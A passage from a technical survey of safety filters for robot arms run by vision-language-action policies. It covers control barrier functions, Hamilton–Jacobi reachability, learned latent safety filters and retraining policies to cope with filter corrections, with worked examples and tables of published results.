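At each control step, the filter solves a quadratic program (QP) to find the command u that minimises |u − u_policy|², the squared difference from the policy's command, subject to the barrier condition. If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. With a single constraint, the solution is a short formula, which Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) give in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*.

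The condition produces forward invariance because h can never fall faster than an exponential:

h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−αt)

The right-hand side never drops below zero if h(0) is zero or positive, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. As with a shield, the proof holds however the policy generates its command. It assumes that the model is exact, that the barrier condition holds at every instant, and that the QP always has a solution.

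### An example in one dimension

Suppose a tool is 0.5 m from an obstacle and has to stay at least 0.2 m away, so h is 0.3 m. With a gain of 2 per second, h may fall by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s. If the policy proposes approaching at 1.0 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 0.6 m/s. When the tool is 0.3 m from the obstacle, h is 0.1 m and the limit is 0.2 m/s. A tool that always moves at the limit is 0.24 m away after one second and never reaches 0.2 m.

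If the obstacle approaches at 1.0 m/s and the tool moves with velocity v toward it, the gap shrinks at v + 1.0 m/s. The condition becomes v + 1.0 ≤ 0.6, so the tool has to retreat at 0.4 m/s or faster. A filter that leaves out the obstacle's velocity would still let the tool advance at 0.6 m/s, and the gap would close at 1.6 m/s.

In three dimensions, the condition limits only the part of the velocity that points at the obstacle. The tool can keep its full speed along the obstacle's surface, which lets a filter steer an arm past the obstacle.

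### Barriers that the motors can satisfy

The example assumes that the tool can change speed instantly. With a gain of 20 per second, the kitchen arm could approach at 1 m/s until it was 5 cm from the margin. But it brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 10 cm to stop, so it would overshoot the margin by 5 cm.

A different problem arises when a hand moves too fast for the tool to retreat as the condition requires. If the hand approaches at 1.6 m/s, the tool must already retreat at its top speed of 1.0 m/s when they are 0.5 m apart. At any smaller distance, no available command satisfies the condition. The hand can then reach the tool while it is still moving, which would violate the kitchen claim.

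Many engineers use a plausible distance function as the barrier, tune the gain and add a slack variable, which lets the solver violate the barrier condition for a penalty. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (Freire and Nicotra, 2025) notes that such candidate barriers lack the safety guarantee of a valid one.

A more rigorous method starts from a backup policy, a simple controller that brings the robot to a safe rest. The engineer defines h as the smallest safety margin the robot would reach if it switched to the backup now. Whenever h is zero or positive, the robot can safely follow the backup's command. This turns the failsafe manoeuvre of the previous section into a barrier. Parma and colleagues use a similar barrier based on a full stop.

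Freire and Nicotra use a whole family of backups. The policy π(x, r) brings the robot to rest at a reference position r, and the barrier, which they call a dynamic safety margin, is

Δ(x, r) = the smallest value of c along the predicted motion under π

Here c measures the distance to the nearest limit, including motor limits. The QP chooses the command and how fast r moves. With a suitable gain function, it provably always has a solution, because the robot can follow π and leave r where it is. In practice, the program predicts a finite stretch of motion that ends in a region already known to be safe, and checks that motion at a finite number of times.

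In a simulated test of the method, a cart balancing a pole had to move 4 m without passing 4.5 m, tilting the pole by more than 20° or exceeding its motor's force limit. An ordinary controller broke the limits. A barrier with one fixed backup, which stopped the cart wherever it was, stayed within them but responded more slowly than the version with a moving reference. The proof assumes an exact model and no disturbances.

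### Covering every link

A barrier on the gripper alone does not stop the forearm from knocking over a glass. Any point on the arm moves at a velocity J(q)q̇, where q̇ contains the joint speeds and the Jacobian J(q) follows from the arm's geometry. This velocity is linear in q̇, so each protected point adds one linear inequality to the same QP. The arm's surface has infinitely many points, so the QP cannot include a separate constraint for every one.

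In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) solve this by placing sample points so that every part of the surface is within ε of one. They also enlarge every obstacle by ε. If the sample points stay outside the enlarged obstacles, the whole surface stays outside the real ones. When the gripper picks something up, the program adds points around a box that contains the object. In simulation, including the held object raised the share of collision-free runs from 76.7% to 91.2%.

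*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, each with its own inequality. With stationary hazards, this reduced the share of runs with collisions to 25.2%, from 31.3% with a gripper-only barrier. The elbow and upper arm remain unprotected.

### Time between updates and errors in measurement

A computer holds each command for a short step, so it cannot enforce the condition at every instant. Some filters use a discrete-time version:

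h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now), with γ between 0 and 1

This keeps h from becoming negative at any step if the program predicts the next state correctly. The margin also has to cover what happens between steps.

The obstacle's motion usually needs a larger allowance than the robot's. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 8 cm in a 0.05 s step, and 40 cm if the system measures its position only every 0.25 s. Measurement error must also be subtracted from h. The kitchen example's error of 0.05 m lowers h in the one-dimensional example from 0.3 to 0.25 m and the speed limit from 0.6 to 0.5 m/s. For a worst-case claim, 0.05 m must be the largest possible error, not a typical one.

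Researchers disagree about whether to filter single actions or whole chunks. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) argues that correcting each action separately is a poor fit for VLAs, and applies a discrete-time barrier to the chunk. Wilkinson and colleagues object that a filter acting only on chunks responds too slowly when something enters the workspace. They turn the chunk into a continuous path and, on a real arm, filter the motion along it 150 times a second. This seems the better choice near people, because a hand can enter the workspace in the middle of a chunk.

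### From camera images to a barrier

A control barrier function for a vision-language-action (VLA) policy requires the shapes and positions of obstacles, which the policy does not output. It also requires identifying which object the robot is supposed to touch, since a barrier around a bowl would prevent the robot from picking it up.

*VLSA* uses a vision-language model, a network that answers written questions about images, to name the most dangerous obstacle. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The program discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h is the distance between the two. Solving the QP takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

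The theorem in *VLSA* guarantees that the gripper never touches the obstacle if one ellipsoid fully encloses the gripper and the other fully encloses the obstacle. The perception system must therefore identify the right object and capture all of it. Discarding a fifth of the points removes stray measurements, but it can leave the neck of a bottle outside the ellipsoid. On SafeLIBERO, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. When the gripper could move but not rotate, collision-free runs rose from 18.7% to 77.9%, a difference of about 59 percentage points, which is the 59% improvement mentioned earlier.

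In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the VLA itself to identify the target. They found that one attention head, a component that weights different parts of the image, concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter treats every other object it tracks as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, it treats all of them as obstacles, including the target. The filter updates the obstacles' positions at every step and stops the arm if the QP has no solution.

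They describe their barrier as a practical margin and not a formal certificate of separation. This is too modest about the geometry. For two ellipsoids and a direction n of length 1, their function is

h = n · (gripper centre − obstacle centre) − gripper half-width − obstacle half-width

with both half-widths measured along n. If h is positive for any n, a plane perpendicular to n separates the ellipsoids, so they cannot overlap. The guarantee is weak for other reasons. The QP uses a linear approximation of h, the arm follows its commands imperfectly, nothing protects the other links, and the condition leaves out the obstacles' velocity.

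With moving obstacles, collisions occurred in an average of 27% of runs with the filter and 71% with one that received exact obstacle positions only once, at the start. With stationary obstacles, the rates were 27% and 21%, respectively. The extra computation takes 49.3 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond control step on a powerful workstation, leaving almost no spare time even when the policy runs in parallel.

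Agarwal's method finds the hazard as *VLSA* does, then tracks it by following small patches of the image. It updates the ellipsoid's position every five steps, or 0.25 s, but keeps its shape and orientation fixed. Across six kinds of test, five of them with moving hazards, collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3% of runs, and the safe success rate rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. On a small physical arm, contact occurred in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

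The invariance proof for this filter assumes a fixed hazard with exactly known geometry, so Agarwal presents the results with moving hazards as empirical. The hazards in those tests moved at only 5 cm/s, or about 1 cm between updates. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s would travel 40 cm in the same time.

Wilkinson and colleagues build h from a map of occupied space instead of fitting a shape to each object. They solve Poisson's equation in the free space, with h fixed at zero on every obstacle surface and a negative source term everywhere else:

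∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = a negative function

The solution is smooth, positive in free space and zero at the obstacles, whatever their shape. The barrier condition also includes the change in the barrier function h caused by moving obstacles. A map with 1 cm cells throughout the workspace took 262 milliseconds to process. Using 3 cm cells, with 1 cm cells only around the task, reduced this to 8.5 milliseconds.

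The guarantee holds only if the map never understates an obstacle and the arm follows its commanded joint speeds. On the real arm, the program clears a box-shaped region of the map around the target object so that the gripper can reach it. A hand in that region could also disappear from the map. The team demonstrated the filter with a person and a ball entering the workspace, but reported no collision rate for the real arm.

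| Filter and test | Parts protected | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA*, stationary obstacles | Gripper | 83% | 31% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | Gripper | 76% | 27% |
| Agarwal, mostly moving hazards | Gripper, wrist, forearm | 66% | 27% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, stationary obstacles | Whole arm and held object | 77% | 9% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the teams counted collisions differently. Agarwal counts any run in which the hazard moves by more than 1 mm, even if something other than the robot pushed it. Of the collisions that remained with the filter, only 48% included recorded contact with the robot. Wilkinson and colleagues exclude contacts in which the simulator's simplified shapes touch but the visible objects do not. When they ran the *VLSA* filter under their own rules, it collided in 27%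 of runs, compared with 9% for theirs. But the *VLSA* filter also completed more tasks, so the two had similar safe success rates (54% and 52%).

### Collisions that better perception does not prevent

*VLSA* attributes its remaining collisions to perception and to the unprotected links, but later tests suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of filter exact obstacle positions and added constraints for the arm's links. The robot still collided in 16% to 38% of runs, depending on the task, with 3,200 runs per task. They had tuned the filter for the highest rate of safe success, which may have favoured riskier settings. Some of the lower collision rates also came from runs in which the robot failed before reaching the obstacle.

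Agarwal measured how perception affects collisions. In the test where the hazard moved 30 cm away, the robot collided in 30.3% of runs when the filter used only the hazard's starting position, 22.4% when it tracked the hazard, and 18.4% when it had the hazard's exact shape and motion. With stationary hazards and exact geometry, the robot still collided in 14.4% of runs with the five-ellipsoid filter. The causes probably include the unprotected upper arm, approximate link motion and steps in which the QP had no solution. Average collision rates can also obscure serious errors. In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model named the wrong object, and the filter guarded that object instead of the hazard.

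Wilkinson and colleagues list three causes of failure for their own filter: obstacles that no camera saw, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and contact with the simulator's oversized shapes, which disturbed the arm's tracking. In each case the theorem's assumptions did not hold, so the failures don't contradict it, but a certifier needs to know how often this happens on the real robot.

### Getting stuck and going in circles

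Even a perfect barrier filter can stop a robot from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot is moving across a flat surface and a round obstacle lies directly between it and the goal. When the robot reaches the obstacle, its controller commands a velocity straight into the obstacle. The filter removes all of that velocity, so the robot stops at what control theorists call an undesired equilibrium.

If the controller pulls equally hard in every direction, this equilibrium is unstable, and a robot slightly off the centre line slides around the obstacle. But if the controller corrects sideways errors more than four times as strongly as forward ones, it pulls the robot back to the line and the equilibrium becomes stable. A robot starting anywhere in a region of positions then ends up there.

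*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stable undesired equilibria can occur with many controllers and filter settings, even when the safe set is convex. Filtered systems can also enter limit cycles (closed loops that the robot repeats forever) or move away without bound. The paper gives conditions that rule out each of these last two behaviours.

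Chen and colleagues offer a remedy for systems with linear dynamics and a linear controller u = −Kx. They keep h fixed and tune the controller's gains K, the barrier gain α and the weights that penalize corrections in some directions more than in others. The program simulates the filtered system from 512 random starting points and scores each path by its distance from the goal, along the way and at the end. It then adjusts the settings to lower the score. Every adjustment must satisfy a Lyapunov condition, which ensures that the unfiltered controller still reaches the goal.

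They tried this on three simulated problems in the plane:

- **A round workspace.** The original settings produced two undesired equilibria, one of them stable. After tuning, none appeared.
- **One round obstacle.** Some paths ended at the obstacle's edge before tuning, and all reached the goal afterwards. An unstable equilibrium remained, which no linear controller with this filter can avoid.
- **Five elliptical obstacles in a box.** Three stable equilibria trapped many paths. After tuning, the remaining equilibria were unstable and every sampled path reached the goal.

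The proof shows that the unfiltered controller stays stable during tuning, but the evidence that every trap disappears comes only from sampled paths. The method doesn't carry over directly to a VLA, which has no gain matrix K. An engineer could still tune the barrier gain and the weights around a fixed VLA, but the stability proof would no longer apply.

Similar behaviour occurs with VLAs. Wilkinson and colleagues saw the robot keep trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that corrections can also lead to out-of-distribution states.

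### When no command is allowed

Several obstacles can make the QP infeasible, meaning no command satisfies all the constraints. In the one-dimensional example, the tool must retreat from the approaching obstacle at 0.4 m/s or faster. If a wall stands 0.3 m behind the tool and has the same 0.2 m margin, the tool can retreat at no more than 0.2 m/s, so no speed satisfies both constraints.

The filter's response matters because the robot is already in danger when this case arises. Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original command, so the arm loses protection when it may need it most. Park and colleagues' filter commands zero motion instead, which is more cautious, but nobody has verified that the arm can stop in time. A backup-based barrier avoids the problem for the limits it models, because the backup is always a solution. For the kitchen arm, an engineer could also place a shield after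 the barrier filter. The filter would steer the arm around the bottle, and the shield would stop the arm when the person came too close.

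## Computing and learning the set of states from which the robot can stay safe

A barrier filter needs a function h whose safe set the robot can stay in, and a plausible guess at h often lacks this property. Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability, a method from control theory, computes such a function from a model of the robot. For small systems, its accuracy depends on the resolution of the grid used to compute it. For an arm that works from camera images, engineers have to train a neural network to approximate the function, and the proof of safety does not hold for the approximation.

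### The safety value function

The method starts from a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative in every state that violates the constraint. It could be the distance to an obstacle, for example. The safety value function V(s) is the worst margin the robot will meet from state s if it acts as safely as it can:

V(s) = max over policies of (min over future times of ℓ)

The robot can stay safe forever from state s if V(s) is zero or positive. Otherwise, it will fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

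No program can compare every possible future, but the value function satisfies an equation that links each state to the next:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a. In words, the worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin after the best available action. To solve the equation, a program divides the state space into a grid, sets V = ℓ in every cell and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, each cell holds the worst margin over the next k steps. The program stops when the values no longer change.

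The filter predicts the state that the policy's action would lead to, and allows the action if V is above a small threshold there. Otherwise the robot takes the safest action, the one that leads to the state with the highest V. According to the equation, V(s) is never larger than the value after the safest action, so that action never lowers V. A robot that starts with V at or above zero therefore always has an action that keeps V at or above zero.

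This safe set is also the largest possible, because V accounts for every manoeuvre the robot could make, including swerving, while a braking shield relies on braking alone. An exact HJ filter therefore intervenes only when necessary.

The equation allows for disturbances by assuming the worst one follows each action. In the kitchen example, the disturbance is the person's hand. With the reaction delay and position error included, V reaches zero at a separation of 0.73 m, the same separation the shield required.

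### A robot braking in front of a wall

Suppose a robot is at distance d from a wall, drives towards it at speed v and can brake at a. It needs v²/(2a) to stop, so with ℓ = d the value function is

V(d, v) = d − v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² is safe if its distance d from the wall is at least 0.1 m. When d is 0.08 m, V is −0.02 m. The robot has not touched anything yet, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s.

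Suppose a learned value function is 0.03 m too high. It gives this state a value of +0.01 m and misclassifies it as safe, along with every other state between 0.07 and 0.1 m from the wall. An engineer can compensate by raising the filter's threshold to 0.03 m, which gives up very little space. But this works only if 0.03 m is the largest error in any state. Training reduces the average error but does not establish the largest.

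### Why exact computation stops at a few dimensions

The braking robot has two state variables, so a grid with 50 points per variable has 2,500 cells. With six variables, the grid has about 16 billion. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so its grid has 50¹⁴, or about 6 × 10²³, cells. Storing one four-byte number per cell would take more than two trillion terabytes. Including the position and velocity of a single hand would add six variables.

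A neural network can represent V without a grid. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, note that DeepReach, a well-known method of this kind, reduces the memory cost but gives no guarantee about how much of the true set it covers. The other common approach is reinforcement learning. One network, the critic, estimates the value after each action, and another, the actor, learns to choose the safest action. They learn from simulated steps, using a modified equation:

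V(s) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The discount γ, set slightly below 1, makes repeated updates converge to a single solution. It also makes the value too optimistic because it mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than the worst future one. Suppose the margin is +1 for the next n steps and then −1 whatever the robot does. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive when the failure is 69 or more steps away, so a filter with a threshold of zero would classify the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. The error disappears as γ approaches 1.

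### Where the proof is lost and what can restore it

The proof requires V(s) to be no larger than the value after the safest action, in every state of the safe set. Training makes this roughly true in the states it visited. If V has the wrong sign in even one other state, the robot can leave the true safe set. The learned actor can also miss the safest action, so the robot may fail from a state where it could still have recovered.

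Formal verification can restore a worst-case proof for small systems. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and Wei (2024) trained a network, searched for states where it violated the required conditions, and then used a verifier to guide further training. They obtained verified value functions on all nine of their benchmark control tasks. Such a proof applies to the system's mathematical model, and nobody has such a model for some tasks, such as pouring rice from a bottle.

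*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses sampling to restore a weaker guarantee. It tests a learned safe set on random states to bound the probability that the set is wrong. An engineer can tolerate some outlier errors in the network by accepting an even weaker guarantee. The guarantee has the same weakness as X-Safe's, since a policy might steer the robot every time into a small region of the set where failure is unavoidable.

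### Reachable sets learned from data

Huang, Xie and colleagues use sampling for a different problem, which is predicting the states a system will visit without a model of it. They record many runs with random starts and inputs, and train a diffusion model on the states at each moment. To test whether a new state belongs to the reachable set, they add a little noise to it and measure the network's error in estimating that noise. The error is small for states like those in the data, so they count a state as reachable if its error is below a calibrated threshold.

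They prove that, with a chosen confidence over the calibration data, the chance that a new state falls outside the set is at most α at every time step. They used α = 0.1% and a confidence of 80%.

| System | State variables | Share of states missed |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 2 | 0.08% |
| Flat model of a quadrotor | 6 (set computed for 2) | 0.091% |
| Chemical reaction on a grid | 8,192 | 0.008% |

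The guarantee does not require an accurate diffusion model. On the oscillator, the miss rate stayed at 0.08% for every network size, and a worse network only made the set less precise.

However, the last row seems to lack the guarantee. Using a fifth of its 10,000 runs for calibration gives 2,000 states per time step. The test would need about 5,500 to establish a 0.1% limit on the miss rate at the confidence required for each of the 50 steps, even if the set missed none of them. The measured miss rate is a test result, which is still good evidence but not a guarantee.

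Unlike worst-case reachable sets, these data-driven sets may exclude rare states, but a shield has to cover rare events such as a fast hand movement. The 0.1% also applies to each time step separately, so over the oscillator's 300 steps, the theorem allows up to 30% of runs to leave the set at some point. If people move differently around the real robot than they did in the recordings, the guarantee no longer applies.

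### Learning the value function from camera images

Latent safety filters apply HJ reachability to hazards that nobody can write as a formula, such as spilling. They rely on a world model, in which an encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a second network predicts the next z given the robot's action. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier trained on these labels serves as ℓ(z). Reinforcement learning then solves the discounted equation using the world model's predictions.

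Early latent filters switched abruptly between the policy's action and the safest action, which often prevented the robot from finishing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) instead use the learned value function as a barrier, so that the filter can make smaller corrections. They found that this is difficult because a classifier's output jumps from "safe" to "failed", so the value function is nearly flat until just before failure and can't be used to tell which of two actions is safer. They also found that the critic learns mostly from the safety policy's cautious actions, so it estimates the value of the task policy's actions poorly.

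LatentCBF penalises steep changes in ℓ during training and takes half of the critic's data from a task policy. At run time, it samples thousands of actions, keeps those that satisfy a discrete-time barrier condition, and executes the one closest to the policy's output. Checking 7,600 actions takes about 10 milliseconds.

The team also proves that the steepness of V is at most a fixed multiple of the steepness of ℓ. They conclude that a smooth value requires a smooth margin, but this upper limit shows only that a smooth margin is sufficient. The theorem assumes that γ times the dynamics' sensitivity to the starting state is below 1. With γ = 0.99, this excludes systems in which small differences between states can grow by more than about 1% per step.

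The experiments are more persuasive. A diffusion policy trained on both careful and careless demonstrations had to pick up an open bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues tested each filter 60 times, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
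| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

LatentCBF succeeded in every trial from the start where the policy alone always spilled. It succeeded in only 40% of trials from the start where the policy chose between several grasps, partly because its corrections pushed the robot into out-of-distribution states. In a separate test with a fixed, unsafe lifting motion, a version whose critic was trained without the task policy's data spilled in 20% of trials. Nakamura and colleagues state that the method has no formal guarantee because it relies on learned components.

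### When the world model is wrong

A value function learned inside a world model inherits the model's mistakes. In the braking example, a robot that moves 1.5 times as fast as its model predicts needs 0.225 m to stop instead of 0.1 m. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a similar error with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. With earlier latent filters, the car hit the obstacle. One of these filters checks whether the predictions of several networks differ, but the networks all made the same mistake, so their predictions agreed.

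Cao and Bansal compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. Recent prediction errors set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest value of V inside the ball. When the car began to slip, the errors grew, the lowest value fell, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The guarantee covers prediction errors, not collisions. With high probability, the share of time steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most a chosen target plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. With a target of 10%, an adaptation rate of 0.05 and 100 steps, that term adds 19 percentage points. The steps on which the error is allowed to exceed the radius could be the ones just before a crash. The method also caps the radius using calibration runs, and the theorem assumes that the new run resembles them, which is doubtful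 if the floor has become slippery.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, build caution into training by having an imagined adversary pick the worst plausible next latent state. Conformal prediction limits which states count as plausible, and a detector excludes states unlike the data. On a real robot arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

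### Hazards the cameras cannot show

A safety filter cannot respond to information it does not receive. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a filter on a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It failed in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary colour camera, but succeeded every time when an infrared camera was added.

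Using an infrared camera only during training also helped. The team trained a world model to predict infrared images from colour ones, and the resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera. The filter had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still couldn't determine the wax's temperature, so it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures.

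In another test, a diffusion policy tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A camera shows a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle is full. For more than half of the action chunks that caused a spill, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of one. Kim and colleagues then calibrated the filter to let through about 12% of spills. It let through 14%, both with the camera alone and with an added touch sensor. But because the camera-only filter couldn't tell whether a bottle was full, it limited spills by also blocking most harmless pours. It allowed 18% of pours with empty bottles, while the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60%.

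An encoder can also discard a hazard that is plainly visible. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) placed a block at a random position in a simulated maze where a planner steered a ball. They calibrated three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| Source of the latent state | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
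|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

The ordinary world model learned to predict the ball but ignored the block. On 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, its filter never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one. It still met the 2% target because most hazards involved walls. This is the weakness of marginal coverage described earlier, so a certifier should ask for the miss rate of each kind of hazard. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, though 6% of episodes still ended at a wall. The calibration used random actions, so the 2% limit does not strictly apply to the actions a planner chooses. All the results come from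 one maze.

### Constraints given as images or words

Each filter above enforces one constraint, fixed during training. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the constraint at run time with an image of the situation to avoid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a sentence instead, such as "avoid the wine bottle". Its filter uses the image-and-language part of an existing VLA to encode the camera images, the sentence and the arm's joint readings together, and a single critic learns to evaluate actions for many sentences. When the critic rejects an action, the filter samples alternatives and picks the closest one that the critic accepts.

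The filter was tested on 50 simulated scenes for each of two tasks. In one task the arm moves a block past household objects, and in the other it wipes up dirt. Wiping success is the share of dirt removed.

| Task and filter | Collisions | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, no filter | 76% | 100% |
| Moving a block, exact object positions | 46% | 60% |
| Moving a block, cameras | 46% | 40% |
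| Wiping, no filter | 84% | 62% |
| Wiping, exact object positions | 48% | 9% |
| Wiping, cameras | 72% | 6% |

The filter reduced collisions, but they remained common and the robot did much less of its work. Better perception alone would not fix this, since the arm collided in nearly half of the scenes even with exact positions. Using one critic for many constraints also makes the filter less effective. In the wiping task with exact positions, using a separate filter for each object reduced collisions to 18%.

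The filter responded to the wording when the objects were familiar: the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and a permitted one in 74%. With objects the filter had not seen in training, these rates were 52% and 60%, so the wording made little difference. On a task of stacking three blocks in a given order, the unfiltered controller always broke the order. With the camera-based filter, the robot grasped no wrong block in 80% of scenes but completed the stack in only 52%.

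Training the critic requires a margin function for every sentence. Tabbara and colleagues computed theirs from distances in the simulator, which aren't available in a real kitchen. They also tested whether eleven vision-language models could judge from images if a constraint had been violated. The most accurate model detected only 56.4% of the failures, although newer models may do better. Tabbara and colleagues don't guarantee that the robot will obey the sentence.

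### Using the value to train the policy

A safety value can also shape the policy during training, so that the robot needs fewer corrections later. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, do this for diffusion policies that learn by trial and error in simulation. Their method, RADPO, trains a critic to estimate

V_reach(s) = average of γᵀ

where T is the number of steps until the first violation, and a run without a violation counts as zero. Unlike the HJ value, a high number here means danger. It also describes what the current policy will do, whereas the HJ value describes what the best possible policy could do. A robot half a metre from the wall at 1 m/s is safe according to the HJ value, but V_reach is high if the current policy never brakes.

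V_reach is not the probability of a violation either, because it discounts later violations. With γ = 0.9, the value used in the experiments, V_reach is 0.35 for a violation that is certain to happen in ten steps, the same as for a 35% chance of an immediate violation.

RADPO subtracts a multiple of V_reach from the reward at each step. The multiple grows when recent runs exceed a budget of violations and shrinks when they stay below it. To improve the policy, RADPO samples 32 actions in each state, scores them with a critic trained on the reduced reward, and trains the diffusion network to produce the higher-scoring ones more often.

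Simsir and colleagues compared RADPO with five other safe-learning methods on ten simulated tasks, with six runs each. Each 1,000-step episode allowed up to 25 unsafe steps. On the two tasks that involve circling inside a boundary, RADPO earned more reward with fewer violations than any other method. It also earned the most reward on the two tasks with a target to reach among hazards. Other methods did better on two of the six tasks with a speed limit, one using a four-legged robot and the other a one-legged robot. Without the safety penalty, the same diffusion method earned high rewards but generally took far more unsafe steps than allowed. When the team applied the penalty to the weights of the sampled actions instead of the reward, learning became unstable on two of the three tasks they tried.

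The team describes V_reach as a training signal, not a safety certificate. A policy that exactly meets the budget is still unsafe for 2.5% of its steps, which violates the kitchen claim. RADPO could make dangerous proposals rarer, but a shield would still have to stop the arm when one occurred.

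## Training policies that stay safe and useful when a filter intervenes

A filter that steers an arm around obstacles can prevent every collision and still make the arm fail at its task. This happens because the filter moves the arm into states unlike those in the policy's training data, a problem called distribution shift. Engineers can reduce the problem by retraining the policy on more varied demonstrations. Some researchers train the policy to avoid hazards itself, so that it can run without a filter.

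### How a correction leads to failure

Suppose every demonstration for the kitchen arm moved the tool straight from the counter to the pan, and a bottle now stands on that line. The policy samples a chunk of actions that goes through the bottle, and a barrier filter pushes the tool 15 cm to the left. The wrist camera now shows the pan from an angle that appears in no demonstration. The network is accurate only near the demonstrations, so its next chunk is poor. It may send the tool back towards the bottle, where the filter corrects it again, or past the pan. Each poor action can take the arm further from the demonstrations, none of which shows how to return.

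In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) call an extreme case of this a safe dead end. An action leads to a safe dead end if it passes the safety check but leaves the policy with no chance of finishing the task safely. Retraining can help because a different policy might still finish from the same state.

The filter's proof still holds in these states because it doesn't depend on the quality of the policy's proposals. But an operator whose robot keeps failing has a reason to loosen the filter. For the kitchen arm's braking shield, lowering the assumed hand speed from 1.6 to 1 m/s would cut the required separation from 0.73 to 0.55 m. The arm would stop less often, but the guarantee would no longer cover hands moving faster than 1 m/s.

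### InteR-VLA: more varied demonstrations

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether varied demonstrations help a policy cope with corrections. Their method, InteR-VLA, changes only the training data. They used a real arm with two VLAs, π0.5 (a successor to π0) and GR00T N1.5. The tasks were to put a sponge into a basket and to close a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every test.

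Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task. Fifty were ordinary direct motions, and the other 150 were one of three kinds:

- **Ordinary.** More direct motions, with obstacles present but not in the way.
- **Varied.** Curved paths and paths shifted to the left or right, with no obstacles.
- **Avoidance.** Paths above, to the left of and to the right of an obstacle that blocked the direct route.

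The filter was the one from *VLSA*. The table gives the safe success rate over 20 rollouts per cell.

| Task and model | Ordinary data, no filter | Ordinary data, filter | Varied data, filter | Avoidance data, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

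The arm collided in every rollout without the filter and in none with it, but π0.5 trained on ordinary data rarely finished its tasks when the filter was on. Its success rate, including unsafe successes, fell from 30% to 5% on the sponge task and from 45% to 5% on the drawer task. GR00T N1.5 fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task but did about as well as before on the sponge task (40% against 35%), so the harm from the filter's corrections depends on the model as well as the training data.

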